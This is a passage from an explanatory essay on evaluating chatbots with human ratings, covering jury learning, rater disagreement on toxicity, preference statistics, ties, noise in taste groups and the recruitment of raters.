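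The result is more useful as a shortlist for users to choose from than as a way of assigning systems to them. In the opening example, this method would give A and B equal probabilities, so both belong on the list. Picking one at random for each user produces a mean of 3.9, which is worse than giving everyone B.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

A developer who can release only one system still has to decide whose opinions to average, and usually averages those of whoever happened to rate it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. Its evaluator predicts the score each rater in a dataset would give, and the person using it chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The evaluator draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of these averages.

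In one study, 17,280 people rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from identifying the individual rater rather than their demographic group.

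The evaluator's gain in accuracy could still come mostly from learning how severe each rater is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding one fixed correction per rater made a toxicity model far more accurate for individuals, but they don't compare their evaluator with that baseline. This matters less for toxicity than for taste, since a community may reasonably want a stricter jury. When a jury chooses between two chatbots, each juror's severity shifts both scores equally, so only differences in taste can change the result.

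Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, and the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed in 46% of pairs of ratings for the reversed comments, compared with 37% for the others.

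For dialogue, a developer could choose jurors by taste instead of demographics. If a survey shows that a third of cello students dislike personal questions, four of the twelve jurors should be people like Owen. This requires an evaluator that predicts Owen's ratings of conversations well, and the toxicity results don't show that one exists.

A jury changes only whose scores go into the average. Six jurors like Marta and six like Owen would give the cello conversation a 3.5, the same unhelpful score as before. A developer can also keep adjusting the jury until their preferred system wins. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries, which would make such adjustments easier to catch. They also warn that companies may blame the jury for decisions the companies are responsible for.

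### What to publish beside a mean

For the opening example, a few extra rows are enough to show what the means hide:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation across raters | 1.5 | 0 |
| Share of raters who prefer it | 60% | 40% |
| Mean in the larger taste group | 5 | 4 |
| Mean in the smaller taste group | 2 | 4 |

In real data, the standard deviation across raters partly reflects how harshly each rater scores, so developers should also publish the spread of each rater's difference between the two systems. If nearly everyone's difference is close to the average, one system suits everybody about equally well. In the example, the differences are +1 and −2, so the mean difference of −0.2 doesn't match any rater's preference.

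Reports of how many people prefer each system should also include the share of ties. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with pairs of models on subjects of their own choice. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Leaving out the ties on that second question would present the views in about a third of the responses as the view of the whole group.

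Results by taste group are the easiest to get wrong. If a developer groups people by which system they scored higher, each group will appear to prefer a different system even when all the differences are noise. Noise also inflates the apparent gain from matching each person to the system they scored higher. Suppose two systems are equally good for everyone, but each person's average score for each system has a standard error of half a point. Matching would then seem to raise the mean score by 0.28 points. Developers can avoid both errors by using half of each person's dialogues to form the groups and choose the systems, and the other half to calculate the results.

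Petrova and colleagues show how to report results for groups that are known in advance. They estimated an overall strength for each of 28 models, plus adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Their method pulls uncertain adjustments toward zero, much like the shrinkage of raters' weights described earlier. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

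Ranks exaggerate such differences when models are nearly tied, as many of the lower-ranked ones were, so a report should also give the scores and their margins of error. Grouping raters by age is also a poor substitute for grouping them by taste, because two 60-year-olds can disagree about personal questions as much as Marta and Owen do.

Finally, readers need to know where the raters came from. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a free website open to anyone, which attracts people who like testing chatbots. Petrova and colleagues criticise this kind of self-selection, and instead recruited paid participants in fixed demographic groups and weighted the results to match census figures. They work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have an interest in making this criticism, but it is sound.

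Weighting raters to match the census makes sense for a product meant for the general public. For a chatbot that advises cello students, 50 cello students would be more informative than a representative sample of the country. Even so, a 60% preference among 50 people has a standard error of seven percentage points. Developers should also state how many dialogues each person scored, whether the raters had held the conversations themselves, and how many people they excluded and why. If they removed raters for disagreeing with the panel, the results may leave out people whose tastes differ from the majority's.
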